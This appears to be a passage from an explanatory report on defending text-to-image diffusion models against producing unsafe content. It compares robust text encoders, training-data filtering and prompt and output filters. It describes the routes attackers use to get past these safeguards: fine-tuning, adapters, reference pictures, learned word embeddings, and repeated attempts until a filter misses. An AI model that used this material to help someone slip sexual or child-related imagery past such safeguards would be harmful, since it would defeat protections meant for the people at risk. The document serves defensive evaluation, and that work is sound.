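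Short tests can make a defence look better than it is. Mansi and colleagues fine-tuned their TRuST model on 349 nude pictures for 30 steps, and the share of images that a detector flagged rose only from 0.274% to 0.379%. That is a good result against such a small attack, but the protected ESD model had also looked safe after 50 steps, at 4.23%, before reaching 38.03% after 300. TRuST needs a longer test to show how much harder it makes an attack.

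### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove pictures of the concept from the training data. The denoiser would then never learn to draw the concept from those pictures, so other conditioning or a different starting noise would have nothing to recover. This would protect against more kinds of input than a robust encoder does, but in practice filters miss some pictures, and models can still produce the concept by combining other things they have learned.

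Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a partial example, because its developers used a classifier to filter sexual content from its training data. In Li and colleagues' tests, between 15% and 32% of attacks with unsafe prompts still succeeded against it. Filtering worked better in an earlier project, described by Creţu and colleagues, that removed all pictures of people from the training data. Its researchers then couldn't get the model to draw people at all, though few users would accept that limit.

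Creţu and colleagues studied a narrower filter that child-safety organisations recommend. It removes pictures of children from training data that also contains adult sexual content, so that the model can't combine the two. For ethical and legal reasons, they tested a harmless combination instead, a child wearing glasses. They compared more than 20 ways of detecting pictures of children, and the best found 93.9% of them. They estimate that their filter left about 9,800 pictures of children in a set of 2.3 million and more than 500,000 in a set of 34 million.

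They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but at most 12 attempts were needed for a 95% chance of success. After fine-tuning, the filtered model needed as many attempts as the unfiltered one for the larger data set, and one more for the smaller. They conclude that current filters for this purpose give hosted models limited protection and open models none. Filtering also made the model trained on the larger set worse at drawing playgrounds.

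### Hosted services

A robust text encoder most clearly protects an image model when the model runs as a hosted service, because users can't replace the encoder or send the denoiser their own embeddings unless the company lets them.

Many products accept more than text, and their features change often, so looking at where each kind of input enters the model is more useful than classifying products. These entries are based on the usual designs.

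| What the user supplies | Where it enters | Does the robust encoder process it? |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | Text encoder | Yes |
| A learned word embedding | Token vectors | Yes, but attacks succeed more often |
| A picture to edit | Partly noised starting image | No |
| A reference picture for content or style | Extra vectors that go to the denoiser | No |
| An adapter, a small file of weight changes | Denoiser, text encoder or both | No, and it may alter the encoder |
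| Pictures for fine-tuning | The weights, through training | No |

A service that accepts word embeddings should judge its encoder by the results for learned token vectors and not by those for text.

Fine-tuning through a hosted service gives users some of the control they would have if they held the model's weights. Creţu and colleagues mention that OpenAI has offered fine-tuning for its closed model GPT-4o, and that web services adapt an image model to a particular person without any coding. If a service lets customers train the denoiser on their own pictures, a robust encoder doesn't restrict what the denoiser learns. The company can still inspect the training pictures and the results, which the publisher of a downloadable model can't do.

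### What the encoder adds to filters

A hosted service can also check prompts before generation and pictures afterwards, and users can't easily remove either check when the company runs the software. A prompt filter does much the same job as a robust encoder. SafeGuider, described earlier, did about as well against one set of attack prompts as the best robust encoders do against ready-made ones. Unlike a robust encoder, which returns a harmless picture, a filter can also refuse a request and record it, so the company can notice someone who keeps trying.

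Output filters have a larger advantage. As Li and colleagues explain, these filters check the finished picture, so they don't depend on recognising the prompt. They also cover attacks that use reference pictures, adapters or word embeddings. But the classifier makes mistakes, and an attacker can keep trying until it misses something.

The encoder is useful as an additional layer. Suppose that an output filter misses one unsafe picture in ten and that, without a robust encoder, every attempt produces an unsafe picture. By the formula for $Q$, an attacker needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of getting one past the filter. If a robust encoder lets one attempt in five produce an unsafe picture, and the filter's mistakes are independent of the encoder's, the attacker needs 149. The service then has many more chances to notice and block the account.

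These rates are invented, and the assumption of independence may be too optimistic. Prompts that get past a robust encoder may tend to produce borderline pictures, which a classifier is also more likely to miss. None of the experiments described here tested a robust encoder and an output filter together. The robust encoder adds no time per picture, but a service that accepts reference pictures or adapters needs an output filter with or without one.
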